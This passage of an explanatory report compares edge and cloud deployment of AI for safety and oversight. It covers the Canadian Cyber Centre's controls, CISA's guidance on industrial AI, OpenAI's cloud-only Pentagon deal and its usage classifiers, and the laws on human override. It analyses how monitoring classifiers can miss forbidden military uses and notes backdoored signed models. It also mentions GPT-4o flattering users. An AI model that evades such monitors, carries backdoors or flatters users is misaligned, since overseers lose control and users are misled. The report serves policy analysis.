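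Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). A maker that stays in contact with its edge devices can evidently withdraw a function from the whole fleet within days. Repairing the function is harder, and this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides over safety. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

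## What governments and developers have decided

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after specific incidents. Security agencies and lawmakers usually have to write rules before incidents happen, so they rely mostly on expert judgements about what could go wrong. Experiments and measurements support some of these judgements much better than others.

### The Cyber Centre's controls

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives four warnings about edge AI and lists controls it considers a practical baseline. Owners should digitally sign their models and configuration files, and devices should check the signatures before loading them. The list also includes per-device encryption, remote wiping, and cancelling the credentials of a lost or stolen device. Devices should detect abnormal behaviour on their own, because a cloud security service can't help when the connection is down.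 They should then isolate themselves or switch to a safe mode. Every autonomous or safety-relevant system should also have a kill switch or override that works independently of the AI, and staff should test it regularly.

The Cyber Centre gives no figures for how well these controls work, and each leaves a gap.

| Control | What it should prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed models | Someone replaces the model on a device | The model already had a backdoor when the maker signed it |
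| Encryption tied to one device | A thief runs a copied file elsewhere | A thief reads the decrypted model from memory |
| Local detection | An attack goes unnoticed during an outage | The attack looks normal, like a sticker on a road sign |
| Remote wipe | A thief gets the data and weights from a stolen device | The thief keeps the device offline |
| Independent stop | A machine carries on when its AI is wrong | The harm happens before anyone reacts |

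Remote wiping is the easiest of these to defeat, because a device in a metal box never receives the command. Cancelling credentials is more reliable because the owner does it on a server, so the stolen device can't log in wherever it is.

Local detection can shut down uncompromised devices. The Cyber Centre suggests that small organisations automatically quarantine a device when, for example, it makes a new outgoing connection or its processor use jumps. Suppose that attackers have compromised 10 cameras in the hypothetical fleet of 100,000, and that the rule catches 9 of them but also flags 0.1% of the uncompromised cameras each day. On the first day it would quarantine about 109 cameras, about 100 of them uncompromised. Wrongly quarantining a doorbell is a nuisance, but isolating a pump controller could do more harm than the attack. The agency does advise owners to keep adjusting their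 thresholds.

For driver-assistance systems, the Cyber Centre recommends fail-safes that "default control to the human driver", which fits poorly with the experiments on drivers. Handing control to the driver is reasonable when there is plenty of warning, but in a sudden emergency people often react too slowly, so the car needs to brake by itself. The agency's general advice to add safety hardware that doesn't depend on the AI suits such emergencies better.

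### Four questions about a delivery robot

The Cyber Centre recommends trying the guidance on one real device by answering four questions. The table gives the answers for the delivery robot in the earlier canal example and shows what would change if the robot's model ran in a data centre.

| Question | The robot with its own model | The same robot with a cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| What does it decide by itself? | Its route, its speed, when to cross a road and when to ask for help | The same |
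| What inputs influence those decisions? | Cameras, satellite positioning, maps, remote commands and updates | The same, but the camera pictures have to cross a radio link |
| What happens if it fails or someone compromises it? | It hits somebody or rolls into the canal, or a thief takes the model and stored footage | The same physical harm, and a lost link becomes another cause of failure, but a thief gets no model |
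| What fallback exists? | A remote supervisor, if the link works | The same supervisor, over the same link |

When the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, as with this robot, the Cyber Centre says to put safety mechanisms, network separation and human override first. Here, that could mean a brake that clamps when the power goes off, a top speed that the model can't change, and a separate sensor that cuts the power near a drop. Encrypting the weights can come later. The three safety measures would be just as useful with a cloud model.

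The exercise has no question about time, which is a serious omission. The same supervisor can be a good fallback when the robot is far from the canal and useless when it is 3 seconds away. An owner could fix this by writing next to the fourth answer how much time is available, how long the supervisor takes to respond, and how long an update takes to reach the robot.

### AI in industrial machinery

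For machinery, the Cyber Centre refers readers to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals. The four principles are to understand AI's particular risks, to use AI only where there is a good case, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and fail-safes.

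The two documents largely agree on controls but differ on what makes AI safer or riskier. The Cyber Centre treats running a model at the edge as a source of risk, while CISA and its partners focus more on the type of model and what it controls. They describe small predictive models that run on local controllers beside the equipment and spot anomalies or help keep a process in a known safe state. Large language models typically belong further away, on business networks, where they can work on exported data. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

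They argue this from how language models work and give no failure rates. The models can produce plausible falsehoods, and developers usually build in some randomness, so a correct answer in testing doesn't guarantee the same answer later. That is a good reason to keep a language model away from a safety valve, whether it runs in the plant or in a data centre. But a narrow model can also fail badly, as Uber's did in Tempe.

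The principles also warn that if a company gathers the operating data from many sites in one place, an intruder can use it to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. The Cyber Centre's warnings don't mention this risk of central processing. In other cases, local processing has little benefit. CISA and its partners describe a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A network delay of a few tenths of a second doesn't matter for such a forecast, so the owner can choose between edge and cloud on other grounds, such as cost and data security.

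### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the classified networks of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud. The company excluded edge devices, "where there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons", arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It says cloud deployment also lets it run and update classifiers, programs that screen how a model is used, to check for itself that the department stays within OpenAI's limits.

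Cloud deployment gives OpenAI more control, because whoever holds a copy of a model can leave such filters off. But the announcement gives no figures for how often the classifiers catch a forbidden use, and they may be unable to detect some forbidden uses. For example, a request to rank the vehicles in an aerial photograph by the threat they pose looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a program will pass it straight to a drone. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that a source made a similar objection to The Verge, saying that classifiers can't confirm that a person reviewed the decision before a strike.

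Only some autonomous weapons need an on-board model. A drone that has to keep attacking while the enemy jams its radio does need one. But the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and the two-way delay of 0.4 seconds measured in the 4G driving test would have used less than 1% of that time. A cloud model has even more time when the target is a building and the connection is good.

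A weapon can also split its computing between the device and the cloud. Transformer describes drones of the kind used in Ukraine, in which a cheap Raspberry Pi runs a vision model that recognises targets while the rest of the computing happens in the cloud. A large cloud model could choose the search area, rank the targets and dispatch the drone without running on it. Anthropic reportedly turned down a cloud-only compromise for this reason. According to The Atlantic, as quoted by Transformer, the company considered the distinction between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient".

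The exclusion keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that must work alone, and it prevents an enemy from recovering the weights from a crashed drone. When asked whether its models could power autonomous weapons, OpenAI said it is "confident that this cannot happen." The exclusion doesn't justify that confidence, although OpenAI also relies on its contract, the law and its own cleared staff. The exclusion also doesn't affect weapons that run other software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) mentions a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones whose machine-learning software runs on Nvidia chips.

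### What the contract adds

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban autonomous weapons. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the published clause doesn't forbid OpenAI's model from directing it.

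OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the published wording only describes the Pentagon's directive and doesn't make it part of the contract. On that reading, if the Pentagon relaxed the directive, the permitted uses would expand. The objection seems sound unless an unpublished clause settles the matter, because the published sentence gives the directive's date but includes no promise to keep following that version.

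*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), by a specialist in government contracts, is the most thorough independent analysis of the deal. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety software may be the most meaningful protection in it, because the software can block a use as it happens, while a legal dispute could take months or years. But she asks whether the software would prevail if it blocked a lawful use. A January 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety software. Tillipman also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

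OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that restricts domestic surveillance and requires a new agreement before intelligence agencies such as the NSA can use the service. The announcement contains no change to the terms on weapons or edge devices.

In September, The Intercept published contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. An amended version dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including with combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight", which might answer Tillipman's question. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much power OpenAI has to stop a use it objects to.

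In another document in the release, the department asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The episode shows that the department wanted fewer refusals, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI signed. OpenAI told The Intercept, which is separately suing it over copyright, that the signed agreement still rules out directing autonomous weapons.

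### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover many of the same topics as the Cyber Centre's advice. Three bind manufacturers or AI users in some countries, and the fourth is an internal US military policy.

| Rule | Main duty | Dates | Does the model's location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years | Reporting of exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Partly |
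| UN Regulation No. 156 | A secure, documented process for updating vehicle software | All new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems | Originally from 2 August 2026 for many systems, with a delay proposed | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force, and realistic testing | Current version from January 2023 | No |

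The Cyber Resilience Act should reduce the share of devices that never update. Makers must turn on automatic security updates by default where suitable, though owners can opt out. But devices that are offline can't receive updates, and makers don't have to fix flaws discovered after the support period ends. The Act also requires makers to fix flaws "without delay" but doesn't set a number of days. It is unclear whether regulators would accept anything like the median of 181 days that Linux fixes took to reach Pixel phones.

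The Act applies to products, so where a model runs can affect whether the Act covers it. It covers a camera that recognises faces locally, and also one that sends video to its maker's servers if it needs those servers to do its job. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. A company that builds a language model into a phone therefore takes on duties that it wouldn't have if it offered the same model only through a website. These duties concern flaws that attackers can exploit, so they probably don't extend to a model's tendency to flatter its users, such as GPT-4o's.

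Cars have separate rules. Under UN Regulation No. 156, if an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The Windows computers that crashed in July 2024 needed such a feature. The regulation sets no deadline for issuing fixes, and it doesn't bind Waymo in the United States because the country doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations. The regulation covers software installed in the vehicle. If a carmaker ran the driving model in a data centre and changed it there, the change might fall outside the regulation, even though it would alter how the car drives.

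Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems, such as AI safety components in water or electricity supply, so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to override the system or halt it safely with a stop button or similar control, and must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, so the dates in force may have changed. The Act exempts military systems and leaves most rules for cars to vehicle law.

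These duties are the same for edge and cloud systems, which is sensible because a supervisor can be too slow in either case. But Article 14 sets no minimum time to intervene. A stop button would not help if a machine did its damage in half a second, and a regulator who objected would have to rely on the word "effectively".

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions. Such testing could have revealed the Patriot's overly broad classification criteria if it had included friendly aircraft with faulty transponders. The directive applies to both on-board and remote models. However, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it binds only the Department of Defense, so it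 doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and give controllers adequate monitoring data. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide the failure rates that the current guidance lacks.

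These duties would be hardest to meet for a drone that runs its own model, because it can keep flying after the enemy has jammed its radio. Its designers might have to make it break off the attack whenever it lost contact, which would remove much of the military's reason for putting the model on board.
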